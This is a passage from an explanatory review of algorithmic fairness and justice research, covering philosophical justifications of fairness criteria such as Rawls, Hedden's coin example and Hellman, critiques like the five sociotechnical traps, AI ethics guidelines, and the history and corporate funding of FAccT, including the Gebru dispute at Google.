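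Young's account avoids part of this dispute, because under it a bank can share responsibility for an unjust housing market even if its model is unbiased and it has done nothing blameworthy. But a regulator still has to decide what the bank must do, and people who disagree about equality will disagree about that too.

### Limits inherited from the law

Hoffmann argues that fairness research has copied three weaknesses of American anti-discrimination law.

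In 1978 the legal scholar Alan Freeman showed that courts expected victims of discrimination to identify a blameworthy person and a direct cause, which left wider social conditions unaddressed. Hoffmann thinks that fairness researchers have merely replaced "bad actors" with "bad data" and "bad algorithms". This is only partly right, because disparate-impact law already covers unintended harm, and Barocas and Selbst traced discrimination to ordinary steps in building a model. But researchers usually look for a cause that a developer can fix, and the reasons Black patients receive less care are mostly outside the software.

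Courts have also tended to consider one characteristic at a time. Kimberlé Crenshaw showed in 1989 that Black women lost employment cases because judges compared them with Black men on race and with white women on sex. Fairness researchers have since developed ways to check for unfairness across huge numbers of groups defined by combinations of characteristics. Hoffmann replies that checking combinations doesn't explain how a society comes to rank people. That is true of any statistical test, but one that finds a problem for Black women is still useful to them.

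The third weakness is a focus on rights, opportunities and money. Hoffmann points out that equal error rates can hide unequal harm, because richer people have more time and money to contest a mistake. Suppose a bank refuses 100 good borrowers in a rich district and 100 in a poor one of the same size. If 60 of the richer borrowers and 20 of the poorer ones appeal successfully, 40 people in the rich district and 80 in the poor one are left without a loan, even though the score met its target. Researchers could deal with this case by measuring errors after appeals. Degrading search results are much harder to deal with, because there is no agreed quantity to measure.

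### Five traps

Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, criticise fairness research from the inside, since some of them had worked on it themselves. Computer scientists learn to treat a system as a box with inputs and outputs and to ignore everything around it. Selbst and colleagues argue that fairness is a property of a court or a job market, so nobody can find it by examining the box alone. They describe five traps:

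- **Framing:** researchers model only part of the system that is supposed to be fair.
- **Portability:** they reuse a tool in a different social setting, where it may mislead people or harm them.
- **Formalism:** they treat a formula as the whole meaning of fairness, which also depends on procedure, context and political argument.
- **Ripple effect:** they overlook how a new tool changes the behaviour and values of the people who work with it.
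- **Solutionism:** they never consider that the best answer may involve no technology.

"Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems" illustrates the framing trap with a tool that advises judges whether to release defendants before trial. Suppose the tool recommends detention for equal shares of Black and white defendants, but the judge doesn't always agree.

| Out of 100 defendants in each group | Black | White |
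|---|---|---|
| Tool recommends detention | 30 | 30 |
| Judge releases them anyway | 3 | 12 |
| Judge detains others against the tool's advice | 7 | 2 |
| Detained in the end | 34 | 20 |

The developers could truthfully report that their tool recommends detention equally often for both groups, while the court detains far more Black defendants. This seems to happen in real courts. According to *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (Green, 2021), risk scores have not increased releases as much as people expected, largely because judges respond to them in punitive and racially biased ways.

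Selbst and colleagues recommend widening the frame to include at least one social element, such as the judge. This is practical because a court can record its final decisions as well as the tool's advice. But a finding about one court's judges may not hold in another county, so a wider frame makes a tool harder to reuse.

The solutionism trap raises a harder problem, because choosing not to build a tool also has consequences. Selbst and colleagues accept that without risk scores, judges rely on probation officers' impressions, which can easily be biased. A fair comparison would therefore include the tool, the court as it works now, and reforms that need no tool.

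### Changing what happens after a flag

Green makes the most ambitious objection. Fairness criteria conflict when base rates differ between groups, but Green argues that this conflict seems impossible to resolve only if we treat everything around the decision as fixed. He calls that approach formal fairness and contrasts it with substantive fairness, which aims to reduce social hierarchies such as racial ones.

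Better prediction would not be enough to make the court's decisions just. In the earlier example, groups A and B have 1,000 people each, and 500 people in A and 300 in B will reoffend. A score that predicted every case correctly would satisfy both sides of the COMPAS dispute. But if the court jailed everyone the score flagged, it would still jail 500 people from A and 300 from B. To the extent that poverty and discrimination caused the difference, the court would be punishing people for having lived under those conditions.

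Green applies substantive fairness to pretrial detention in three steps:

1. **Diagnose the inequality.** Black defendants have a higher measured risk partly because of racial hierarchy, and detention makes things worse by costing people their freedom and harming their chances of work.
2. **Look for reforms.** Governments can reduce the difference in risk beforehand through education, welfare and housing. They can also reduce what a high score leads to, by detaining fewer people and offering support instead.
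3. **Ask whether algorithms can help.** They might clear old criminal records automatically, identify people who need support, or document the harm done by police stop-and-frisk searches.

There is some evidence that courts could safely detain fewer people. Green reports that several places stopped seeking detention for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies, and reoffending did not rise. A study that compared randomly assigned judges found that detention prevents some crime in the short term but increases crime later, with no net effect. These results are weaker evidence about defendants accused of serious violence, for whom the choice is hardest.

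Equalizing base rates would remove the mathematical conflict between the criteria, but it could take decades. Changing what a flag leads to leaves the conflict in place but reduces the harm it does. The imperfect score in the earlier example wrongly flagged 200 people from group A and 120 from group B. Those errors are a grave injustice if flagged people are jailed, but a minor waste if they are given a free ride to court.

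If there isn't enough help for everyone, though, the dilemma returns in another form. The strongest complaint then comes from people who need help but whom the score misses, as at the hospital. Green is right that reformers have more options than the fairness criteria suggest, but they still have to choose among those criteria whenever they ration something valuable.

### Turning justice into a specification

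Developers often complain that they can't build anything from a call for justice. Hardt and colleagues can tell a bank where to set its thresholds, whereas Green offers a series of questions. He admits that they are not a precise roadmap and that people will disagree about which hierarchies are unjust. He considers this a strength because achievable reforms vary with time and place. That is a good answer for a legislature, but not for a developer who has to release a model next month. A company can also easily claim to meet a standard that nobody can check.

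Bian and You say colleagues and reviewers have told them that social considerations are not a computer scientist's job. They disagree, and argue that equations can't solve a real problem if researchers ignore the equations' social meaning. Their proposals include better fairness measures, so they see no need to choose between technical work and social considerations.

Abebe and colleagues take a similar view and describe four ways technical work can support deeper change. One is to diagnose a problem by measuring it, as Buolamwini and Gebru did. But measuring a problem doesn't ensure that anyone solves it. Cities, for example, already know a great deal about homelessness and still don't end it.

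They can also make institutions state exactly what they want, which lets critics challenge it. At a bail hearing, the legal question is whether a defendant will flee or hurt someone. Many risk tools instead predict whether the defendant will miss any court date, which people often do because they lack transport or get the time wrong.

People who share a goal can still disagree about whom to help first. Suppose a city has one subsidy to give, which would lower one family's risk of a financial crisis from 90% to 85%, or another's from 30% to 5%. The city should choose the second family if it wants the fewest crises, but the first if it wants to protect whoever is worst off. Abebe and colleagues cite research showing that these two aims can rank households in exactly the opposite order.

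A third role is to show what computers can't do. US immigration officials wanted software to predict whether a visa applicant would become a "positively contributing member of society". In November 2017 a group of computing experts wrote that no computational method could assess this reliably, and the officials later dropped the plan. Such arguments can backfire when they concern only accuracy, because someone may respond by making the tool more accurate. Nabil Hassein argued in 2017, for example, that making facial recognition equally accurate for Black faces is a different aim from limiting police surveillance, and may work against it.

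Lastly, an algorithm can draw attention to an older problem. Many people who would never read a book about poverty policy have read Eubanks on the software that administers it. They risk blaming the software without questioning the policy.

Ferrara's 2026 thesis shows how much of this can be expressed in mathematics. It combines statistical tests with "structural approaches", which study people through their connections and rankings instead of one at a time. A navigation app, for example, can shorten journeys overall while steering customers away from shops in certain neighbourhoods. An audit of individual users would miss this, but a study of the whole road network could find it.

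Ferrara also tests whether a model bases its decisions on different factors for different groups. The method calculates how much each detail about a person contributed to the decision, then trains a second model to predict the person's group from those contributions. If the second model does better than chance, the first treats the groups differently, even if it approves both at the same rate. This partly answers the complaint that formulas ignore procedure. The method isn't a theory of structural injustice in Young's sense, because a map of connections can't determine who has a duty to change them.

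### Fieldwork, participation and refusal

Justice researchers often rely on evidence unfamiliar in machine learning. Eubanks used ethnography, which can show how and why a benefits system fails a particular family, but not how often it does so. A dataset of decisions can show how often failures occur without explaining them. Others work with the people a system affects. Mohamed and colleagues recommend developing systems jointly with communities, and Green wants disadvantaged groups to have a strong voice in deciding which inequalities matter. Involving them can uncover problems that developers would not have thought to measure, but the people who take part may not represent everyone affected, and an institution can consult them and then ignore what they said.

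Research on justice sometimes leads to a decision not to build or sell something. Researchers have published an open letter asking Amazon to stop selling facial recognition to the police, and several American cities have banned police use of it. This kind of work is hard to publish at a machine-learning conference because it produces no new method or improved score. Green adds that computer science departments discourage qualitative research and value new methods over social impact.

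Much of the research on justice has therefore appeared elsewhere. Noble, Eubanks, Benjamin and Costanza-Chock wrote books. Hoffmann published in a journal on communication and society, and Green published in a philosophy journal, as did Mohamed and colleagues. Hassein's argument about facial recognition was a blog post. The papers by Selbst and colleagues and by Abebe and colleagues did appear at a computing conference, but it was FAccT, which specializes in fairness, accountability and transparency.

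## How do the three agendas relate to the wider ethics literature?

Philosophers have long argued about what people owe each other, but psychologists and computer scientists proposed most of the fairness criteria. Philosophers later worked out the assumptions under which each criterion would be right, and some have concluded that most of the criteria are not requirements of fairness.

### How much researchers borrowed

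John Rawls has been the largest philosophical influence on fairness research, according to *Developing a Philosophical Framework for Fair Machine Learning* (2022). In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls imagined people choosing the rules of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what their position in it would be. He thought they would choose equal basic liberties, fair access to jobs and offices, and only those economic inequalities that benefit the worst off.

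Dwork and colleagues cited Rawls to support their rule that similar people should be treated similarly. But *Fairness in Machine Learning* (Binns, 2017) described such borrowing as "limited and somewhat ad-hoc". *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity* (2021) surveyed the technical literature and found that most proposals drew on philosophy but often misunderstood the theories or where they applied.

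These are readers' impressions, and they differ on how common the borrowing was. Few studies, if any, seem to count how often fairness papers cite philosophers. Such a count would also require reading the papers carefully, since a paper can cite Rawls in its introduction and never use his ideas, or rely on equality of opportunity without citing anyone.

### What would make a refusal wrong?

Binns began with philosophers' accounts of discrimination. Some say discrimination is wrong because of the decision-maker's contempt or ill will. The bank's model has neither, so on this view refusing Jamila was discrimination only if people are responsible for the model's prejudice, for example because they built it in, carelessly ignored it, or made the past decisions from which the model learned.

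Others think discrimination is wrong because it fails to treat people as individuals. On this view, almost every predictive model would be objectionable, since such models predict what a person will do from what similar people have done. Frederick Schauer replies that nearly all judgments generalise in this way. An employer who tests applicants instead of rejecting all smokers still relies on how earlier people with similar scores performed. If Schauer is right, the real complaint is often that a generalisation is too crude.

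Neither account fits algorithms well, so Binns turned to egalitarianism, the family of views that people should be equal in some sense. He suggests that "fairness" in machine learning is a placeholder for several of these views, which disagree about what to equalise, such as welfare, resources, or what people are actually able to do.

Egalitarians also disagree about responsibility. Luck egalitarians accept inequalities that result from people's choices but not those that result from bad luck. They would object to a risk score that counts crime in a defendant's family or neighbourhood, even if it had nothing to do with race, because people don't choose their relatives. Elizabeth Anderson replies that people also deserve protection from the consequences of some choices. A woman who gives up paid work to look after her father has chosen a lower income, but it seems harsh to say that she must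 bear the cost.

The right kind of equality may also depend on the setting, an idea that Binns takes from Michael Walzer. Requiring a test seems fair for a job but not for the right to vote, even if everyone can take it. Equal opportunity might therefore suit hiring, while airports should perhaps search all groups equally, even if their risk differs, so that no group feels singled out.

A developer would find much of this hard to use. A bank's records may show that an applicant has a low income, but they rarely show whether she chose it.

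### One criterion worked out in full

Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models*, made the connection to philosophy much more exact. They started from the difference between formal and substantive equality of opportunity. Formal equality requires a bank to judge applicants only on relevant qualifications, so a model that is not given applicants' sex or race would pass. Substantive equality also requires that people have had a fair chance to gain those qualifications.

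Rawls held a substantive view, on which people with the same talent and the same willingness to use it should have the same prospects whatever their background. Economists had already turned this into a formula, and Heidari and colleagues showed that equalised odds, or equal error rates, is a special case of it. For a loan, the derivation goes as follows:

1. Let *Y* be 1 if an applicant would repay and 0 if not. Let *Ŷ* be 1 if the bank approves the loan and 0 if it refuses.
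2. Let *D* be what the applicant deserves, counting only things for which we can fairly hold her responsible, and let *A* be what she gets. Her advantage is *U* = *A* − *D*.
3. The Rawlsian condition is that among people who deserve the same, advantage has the same distribution in every group. For any two groups *z* and *z′*, any level of desert *d* and any level of advantage *u*:

   P(U ≤ u | group z, D = d) = P(U ≤ u | group z′, D = d)

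4. Assume that what she gets is the decision, so *A* = *Ŷ*, and that people deserve a loan exactly if they would repay it, so *D* = *Y*. Then *U* = *Ŷ* − *Y*, which gives four possibilities:

| | Approved | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 0 | −1 |
| Would default | +1 | 0 |

5. Among people who would repay, advantage now depends only on whether the bank approves them. If 80% of the men in this row get a loan, 80% of the women in it must too. The same holds for people who would default.
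6. Equal approval rates within each row are exactly what equalised odds requires.

Almost all the moral content is in step 4. Suppose two women would both default, one because she gambles and the other because her employer underpays women. Equalised odds treats them as equally undeserving. Anyone who thinks the second woman deserves better has a reason to reject the criterion, or at least to reject default as the measure of what someone deserves.

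Other criteria follow from other assumptions. If everyone deserves the same, the Rawlsian condition becomes demographic parity, or equal approval rates.

Justifying equal precision requires a different theory, that of the economist John Roemer. He argued that people's efforts partly reflect their circumstances, so we should compare each person with others in the same circumstances. Suppose Alice has five years of education and Anna has three, while Ben has seven and Bob has five. Rawls's principle would give Alice and Bob the same job prospects because they have the same education. Roemer's would give Alice the same prospects as Ben, because she is the more educated of the two women and he is the more educated of the two men.

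Heidari and colleagues showed that predictive value parity, which requires both flags and all-clears to be equally reliable across groups, is a case of Roemer's principle if people should answer for their predicted risk. We accept that condition for drunk drivers, whom the law punishes for the risk they take even though most never hit anyone, but it sounds odd for loan applicants.

On this reading, the two sides of the COMPAS dispute made different assumptions about desert. This is a useful way to see the impossibility results, but it doesn't show that ProPublica or Northpointe held either theory. The method is also very flexible, because one can choose *A* and *D* to fit the criterion. For example, Heidari and colleagues derive equal accuracy by setting *A* to 1 whenever the model is wrong, which treats a mistaken refusal and a mistaken approval as the same kind of outcome. They rightly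 present this as a flaw in equal accuracy, but it also means that fitting a criterion into the scheme does little to justify it.

Two members of the group, Loi and Heidari, later proposed a general principle with the philosopher Anders Herlitz that a decision rule is unfair if people who are equal in the features that justify unequal outcomes have different statistical prospects of benefit or harm. People still have to decide which features justify unequal outcomes.

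### Coins and rooms

In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, the philosopher Brian Hedden (2021) questioned whether statistical criteria measure fairness at all. He took eleven criteria from the literature and looked for a perfectly fair algorithm that violates them, because a criterion that such an algorithm violates can't be necessary for fairness.

In his example, each person gets a random coin and is then randomly assigned to room A or room B. Each coin is labelled with its true chance of landing heads. An algorithm reads the label, reports that chance as the person's risk score, and predicts heads if it is above 50%. For simplicity, suppose the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply.

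| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 with a 75% chance of heads, 8 with 12.5% | 10 with a 60% chance of heads, 10 with 40% |
| People who get heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Predicted heads | 12, of whom 9 get heads | 10, of whom 6 get heads |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Precision | 75% | 60% |

The algorithm makes mistakes, but no other could be expected to do as well, and it doesn't use information about which room anyone is in. It still violates ten of the eleven criteria. It does worse in room B only because the coins there are closer to fair, which makes their results harder to predict. Unequal base rates can't explain the violations, since half the people in each room get heads.

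Only calibration within groups is met, because the share of people who get heads matches the score in both rooms. Hedden concludes that no statistical criterion is necessary for fairness "except perhaps" this one. He doesn't think calibration is enough for fairness, and he accepts that unequal error rates may be evidence that something is wrong.

Calibration can also conflict with the popular idea that a model should ignore group membership. Suppose the coins have no labels, but we know that every coin in room A has a 10% chance of heads and every coin in room B a 30% chance. An algorithm can then be calibrated only if it uses the room. Hedden would give up the rule against using group membership rather than give up calibration.

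He also argues that a fair prediction can have unjust effects, and that the best remedy is often to change something other than the prediction. For example, a charge for driving into a city at rush hour takes a larger share of a poor driver's income. The city could exempt poor drivers, but it could also keep the charge simple and cut their taxes. Green similarly proposes changing what happens after a high score, but is much more critical of judging an algorithm apart from its surroundings.

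### Are people like coins?

In *People are not coins*, Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) object that a coin's label describes that coin alone. We could check the label by tossing the coin a thousand times, but nobody can release the same defendant a thousand times, so a risk score has to rely on what other people did. Viganò and colleagues argue that this difference matters morally because people have some claim to be treated as individuals, and that equal error rates might be required whenever a score is based on other people's behaviour.

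This shows a gap in Hedden's argument but doesn't establish that equal error rates are required. Hedden partly answers it by repeating the experiment without coins. He imagines randomly assigning loan applicants to two rooms and using any well-calibrated score for defaults, which would normally rest on other people's records. The error rates may well differ between the rooms, but it is hard to see how that difference wrongs anyone on the basis of their room.

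A bigger problem is that the groups in the example are people in different rooms, and nobody has ever been oppressed for being in room B. Hedden admits that races are different, and replies that a single counterexample is enough to show that a criterion isn't necessary for fairness. That is true of a criterion meant for every possible group. But someone could claim only that errors should be equal between groups with a history of injustice, and the coin example isn't a counterexample to that claim.

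Seth Lazar and Jake Stone defend a view of this kind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they consider a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its owner could improve it without burdening others unreasonably. On this view, the bank can address the unfairness by improving the model for that group, for example by collecting better data, and doesn't have to make it worse for everyone else.

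Hedden defends calibration, arguing that a score should mean the same thing for every group. Lily Hu replies that a score can be calibrated for men and women, and for Black and white people, but unless it is perfect, it can't be calibrated for every group a person belongs to. Jamila's score of 70% might be right on average for women but wrong on average for women in her trade, so it is unclear in what sense the score means the same thing for everyone.

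### The case for comparing errors

The law professor Deborah Hellman defends the other side of the COMPAS dispute, with qualifications. In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), she argues that fairness is mostly about how to treat people, so equal precision, which concerns what a judge should believe about a defendant, can't settle whether a tool is fair.

She looks instead at the ratio of false positives to false negatives. A court that uses risk scores must decide how much worse it is to jail someone harmless than to release someone dangerous, and it should weigh these errors the same way for everyone. In ProPublica's figures, the false positive rate divided by the false negative rate is 45 ÷ 28, or about 1.6, for Black defendants and 23 ÷ 48, or about 0.5, for white defendants. The score tends to err by overestimating risk for Black defendants and underestimating it for white defendants.

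Hellman treats unequal ratios as a reason to suspect that the data are biased or that the score adds to an earlier injustice. She doesn't say that they are unfair in themselves, since they also depend on base rates. The coin example supports her caution, because the ratio is 3 in room A and 1 in room B even though nothing there is unfair.

Hedden and Hellman both treat unequal errors as possible evidence of unfairness. They differ more over calibration, which Hedden thinks may be a requirement of fairness and Hellman considers the wrong kind of measure.

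Her main remedy is greater accuracy, and she argues that American law allows more ways to achieve it than developers assume. Unstable housing, for example, may predict reoffending better for white defendants than for Black ones. A model that includes defendants' race as an input could count housing only for the groups in which it helps predict reoffending.

*Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) finds both approaches incomplete. It compares a program that predicts crime from past records with one that detects offences on video, and supposes both have unequal error rates for different races. Many people would still find the first more troubling. Statistical criteria can't explain the difference, and neither can Hellman's idea that a decision may compound an earlier injustice, since unjust social conditions affect who commits crimes in both cases. The paper proposes asking whether the evidence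 would still be informative in a world without the injustice, as a video of a burglary would be but a neighbourhood's arrest record might not. This test matches the intuition well, although it requires guessing what a more just world would look like.

### AI as part of the basic structure

Rawls meant his principles of justice for the "basic structure" of society, not for every decision people make. This structure consists of society's main institutions, such as the constitution, property law and the economy, and how they work together. Gabriel, a researcher at DeepMind, argues in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that AI is now part of this structure. He also notes that Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* mentions technology only three times.

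He gives two reasons, both from Rawls. The first is that many separate fair choices can add up to an inequality so large that some people must accept whatever terms they are offered. Institutions have to correct for this, and software now helps to decide who receives welfare, credit and insurance. The second is that the basic structure of society deeply affects people's lives from the start, and some AI systems now do as well. A low credit score can even help to cause the default it predicts, by raising the interest the borrower must pay.

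If Gabriel is right, such systems have to meet several demands:

- **Publicity:** people must be able to know and accept the reasons behind the institutions that shape their lives. In some settings, an owner's private goals are not a sufficient reason for using a system, and developers should test it and explain its performance in plain language.
- **Basic liberties:** officials must apply rules evenly, which excludes some kinds of algorithmic bias. The list of liberties can also grow, and Gabriel suggests that it may now include protection from invasive surveillance.
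- **Fair equality of opportunity:** removing bias from the moment of decision is not enough, and systems may have to counteract disadvantages that people already have.
- **The difference principle:** inequalities in income, wealth and the social basis of self-respect must work to the benefit of the least advantaged.

This goes well beyond equal error rates, because it gives Jamila a claim to an explanation even if the bank's model treats women and men identically. It is less clear what the difference principle requires of a single bank. Rawls's principles apply to institutions taken together, so a model can be part of the basic structure without having to meet every principle by itself. For example, a society might let banks lend for profit and help poor households through taxes instead.

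Another difficulty is that Rawls developed his principles for an ideal society. *Developing a Philosophical Framework for Fair Machine Learning* reports that Sina Fazelpour and Zachary Lipton found the same approach in fairness research. A principle for a just society may be a poor guide for a court whose arrest records reflect decades of unequal policing. Many researchers on justice prefer Iris Marion Young's account of structural injustice, partly because it starts from unjust conditions like these.

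Rawls's approach also focuses more on what people have than on how others see them, although his list of primary goods includes the basis of self-respect. Some theorists instead explain all injustice as a failure of recognition, so they have to treat even a housing shortage as a kind of disrespect. *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI* follows the philosopher Nancy Fraser, who counts both distribution and recognition as parts of justice. Her approach suits language models because their output can demean a group without denying anyone a resource such as a loan.

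### Machine ethics and computer ethics

Machine ethics, the study of how a machine should reason morally, is easy to confuse with research on fairness, accountability and justice. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), for example, considers building Rawls's ideas about justice into an AI agent's goals. Suppose three people rate one plan 9, 9 and 3, and another plan 6, 6 and 5. An agent that maximises the average rating chooses the first plan, which averages 7 against about 5.7 for the second. An agent that maximises the lowest rating chooses the second plan, whose lowest rating is 5 rather than 3. The text adds that an agent which helps only the least contented person may not be politically realistic.

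Fairness researchers can use the same mathematics as machine ethicists, but they usually ask whether a bank or court treats people justly when it uses software. That question doesn't require the software to have moral views. Machine ethics also offers little on accountability, since an agent with excellent principles may still not be accountable to anyone.

Computer ethics is older and largely concerns the people who build and use computers. In 1985 the philosopher James Moor described its task as filling "policy vacuums", situations in which computers make new actions possible and nobody has agreed on rules for them. Much of this literature deals with privacy, software ownership and professional duties, and the ACM has had a code of conduct for its members since the 1970s. The accountability agenda draws more on this tradition than the fairness criteria do, mainly through Nissenbaum's work.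 Researchers on justice, however, doubt that it would be enough for engineers to follow a professional code.

### The same words in hundreds of guidelines

From about 2016, companies, governments and other organisations published many documents setting out principles for AI. Several groups of researchers collected these documents and recorded which principles each contained.

| Review | Documents | Fairness or justice | Accountability or responsibility |
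|---|---|---|---|
| Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019 | 84 | 68 (81%) | 60 (71%) |
| Hagendorff, 2020 | 22 | About 80% | About 80% |
| Fjeld and colleagues, 2020 | 36 | 100% | 97% |
| Corrêa and colleagues, 2023 | 200 | About 75% | About 67% |

The table doesn't show a trend, because the reviews overlap and the reviewers chose documents differently. Fjeld and colleagues picked prominent documents, which tend to be long and cover many principles. The reviewers also made their own categories. Jobin and colleagues sorted the documents' wording into 11 principles, one of which combined justice with fairness, and Corrêa and colleagues used 17. A brief promise to avoid bias therefore counts the same as a demand to redistribute wealth, so these figures can't show how much of the attention went to justice in the wider sense.

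Organisations can also agree on a word because it commits them to little. A bank, its regulator and a tenants' union could all sign a statement that lending should be fair and still disagree about whether a particular applicant should get a loan. Jobin and colleagues found that the documents converged on a few principles but differed on what these meant, why they mattered, to whom they applied and how to put them into practice. Hagendorff suspected that some principles were popular because engineers can turn them into technical problems.

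*Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science* (Fung and Etienne, 2021) compares a set of Chinese principles with the European Union's requirements, both of which include fairness. The European text is mainly about protecting individuals from discrimination by sex, ethnicity or disability. Under the Chinese principles, developers should eliminate discrimination "as much as possible", but fairness also includes upgrading all industries, reducing differences between regions and preventing data monopolies. A scheme that brought cheap loans to a poor province but scored women more harshly than men would serve the Chinese goal of regional balance while clearly failing the European requirement.

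Fung and Etienne attribute the contrast to Confucian and Enlightenment traditions. Two official documents are weak evidence for such a broad claim, and the governments' different economic aims might explain the contrast equally well. Whatever the cause, the documents clearly differ in wording, and they also differ on privacy. Both protect people's data from companies, but only the European one is also meant to protect it from the state.

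## What institutions carried the research, and who works in it?

Researchers on fairness and accountability had no regular venue of their own in computing until December 2014, when Solon Barocas and Moritz Hardt organised a workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning (FAT/ML) at NeurIPS, the large machine-learning conference. Others soon started similar workshops on recommender systems and language processing. Starting a workshop takes little more than a room and a few dozen interested people, but it does little for a young researcher's career, because hiring committees in computer science give far more weight to papers at full peer-reviewed conferences.

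### FAccT and AIES

That conference, then called FAT\*, first met on 23 and 24 February 2018 at New York University's law school. In a press release the month before, the organizers said they expected more than 450 people, although the program had only 17 peer-reviewed papers and six tutorials. The two keynote speakers were Latanya Sweeney, who directed a data privacy laboratory, and Deborah Hellman, the law professor who later defended comparing error rates between groups.

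The program committee gave one prize to a technical paper on how much accuracy a classifier must lose to be fair. It gave another to technical work that also looked at the social setting, a study by Alexandra Chouldechova and colleagues of the model that Allegheny County used to screen calls about child abuse. Virginia Eubanks criticised the same model in a book that year.

The conference joined the ACM in 2019, and its organisers adopted the present name, FAccT, immediately after the 2020 meeting. By 2020 it had added separate tracks for law and for the social sciences and humanities. Computer scientists treat a conference paper as a finished publication, but lawyers and sociologists mostly publish in journals, which may refuse work that has already appeared elsewhere. FAccT therefore lets authors present a paper without publishing it in the proceedings.

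AIES also began in February 2018, alongside the main AAAI conference in New Orleans. From the start, it covered a wider range of questions than FAccT, including the control of advanced AI. FAccT has since broadened its scope too. According to ACM FAccT's *Reflections on the FAccT 2025 Review Process* (2025), the program chairs widened that year's call for papers because they wanted a "big tent" for research on responsible, safe, ethical and trustworthy computing.

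FAccT has grown quickly:

| Year | Submissions | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 725 | About 175 | 24.1% |
| 2025 | 812 | 218 | 26.8% |
| 2026 | 985 | 325 | 33% |

Submissions to FAccT rose by 21% from 2025 to 2026, but accepted papers rose by 49%. Much of the difference comes from a new review process. In 2026 FAccT accepted 109 papers outright and allowed about three weeks for revisions to 304 others, 216 of which it then accepted. At the 2025 acceptance rate, the 985 submissions would have produced about 264 papers instead of 325, so about 60 of the 107 additional papers reflect a higher acceptance rate. Using the number of accepted papers to measure interest in the subject would therefore overestimate its growth.

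The supply of reviewers hasn't kept up with demand. The number at FAccT fell from almost 700 in 2025 to 640 in 2026, and the chairs had to find emergency replacements for some who stopped responding.

### Company money and company jobs

Technology companies helped fund FAccT from the beginning. Its 2018 funders included Google, Facebook's research division and the software company H2O.ai, as well as the MacArthur Foundation and the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) found that Google sponsored the conference in all of its first three years, and Microsoft and Facebook in two each.

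Companies also employed researchers, some of whom criticised their employers' products. Timnit Gebru was working at Microsoft when she and Joy Buolamwini published their audit of face classifiers, including one from Microsoft. Gebru later moved to Google, where she and Margaret Mitchell led an ethical AI team. Its members helped develop model cards and the five-stage internal audit.

In late 2020, Gebru and several co-authors, including Mitchell and the linguist Emily Bender, wrote a paper on the risks of large language models, such as their energy use and the prejudices they absorb from text on the internet. Managers at Google told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees. She asked who had objected and why, and said she would agree on a date to leave if the answers were unsatisfactory. Google ended her employment at once, saying it was accepting her resignation,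 but Gebru says it fired her.

Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021, after she searched her work email for evidence of how the company had treated Gebru. Google said she had broken its rules by moving confidential files outside the company.

The paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, appeared at FAccT the following month, and the organisers suspended Google's sponsorship that year. *Whose fairness?* (Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) collected 692 papers on AI bias. *Stochastic Parrots* was the second most cited, with 5,297 citations, after the hospital study by Obermeyer and colleagues.

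Gebru founded an independent institute in December 2021 with money from charitable foundations. Jobs on other companies' ethics teams were insecure too. Twitter dismissed most of its machine-learning ethics team in November 2022, after Elon Musk bought the company, and Microsoft laid off one of its ethics teams a few months later.

Jobs in this area still exist, but many of the newer ones involve compliance more than research. In a McKinsey survey that Stanford HAI reports, 17% of organisations in 2025 gave the main responsibility for governing AI to staff who specialise in it, up from 14% a year earlier. Among companies with revenue of at least $30 billion, 41% expected to spend $25 million or more on putting responsible AI into practice. By comparison, Amazon and the US government's National Science Foundation (NSF) together put $20 million into a whole program of academic research on fairness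 in AI.

### Does company money shape the research?

Abdalla and Abdalla compare the technology companies with the tobacco industry. After scientists linked smoking to lung cancer in the early 1950s, tobacco companies set up a body to fund independent research. By 1986 it had spent more than $130 million and supported nearly 2,600 papers, but most of the money went to questions other than tobacco's effects on health. Lawyers often decided what to fund, and they rejected proposals that acknowledged smoking was dangerous.

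The scientists who took this money could do honest work, and the research as a whole would still mislead people, because the funders had chosen the questions. The same could happen with fairness research. A company that sells risk scores might pay for research on equalising their error rates, but not for research on whether courts should use risk scores at all. Peer review wouldn't correct this, because reviewers can't judge papers that were never written for lack of funding.

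Abdalla and Abdalla have good evidence of close ties between large technology companies and this research. From 2015 to 2019, every NeurIPS workshop on ethics or fairness except one had at least one organiser with a current or recent position at such a company, and the exception featured the heads of AI at four big banks. But a workshop could easily meet this test by chance. If 30% of people in the field had worked for a large technology company, and a workshop chose six organisers regardless of employer, the chance that at least one had a company tie would be 1 − 0.7⁶, or about 88%. The finding shows that companies were involved in almost all of these workshops, but not that they controlled them.

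"The Grey Hoodie Project" doesn't claim that the technology companies set out to manipulate research. The tobacco industry's motives became clear only when lawsuits forced it to release internal documents, and no comparable archive exists for the technology companies. The paper cites leaked documents in which Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone". It also notes that Google once dismissed a critic's research because Oracle, a rival, had paid for it, which is much the same argument the paper makes about Google.

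Companies sometimes respond to such concerns by inviting critics to work with them. In 2016 Google, Microsoft, Facebook, IBM and Amazon helped found the Partnership on AI, which brings companies together with universities and charities. The human rights organisation Access Now later left, saying it had not found that the partnership changed how member companies behaved.

At FAccT in 2022, Meg Young, Michael Katell and P. M. Krafft returned to the subject in *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference*. They drew on medicine and public health, where people have long worried about companies funding the evaluation of their own products, and were especially concerned about research that never appears. This kind of influence is very hard to measure. Gebru's dispute with Google became public because she refused to give way, but outsiders can't count any papers that other researchers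 quietly withdrew or never proposed.

Abdalla and Abdalla would prefer researchers to take no company money, or at least much less of it, rather than simply disclose it. The main objection is that companies have the systems, the data and the staff who understand both. Obermeyer and colleagues, for example, relied on the manufacturer's cooperation to confirm their findings about the hospital risk score.

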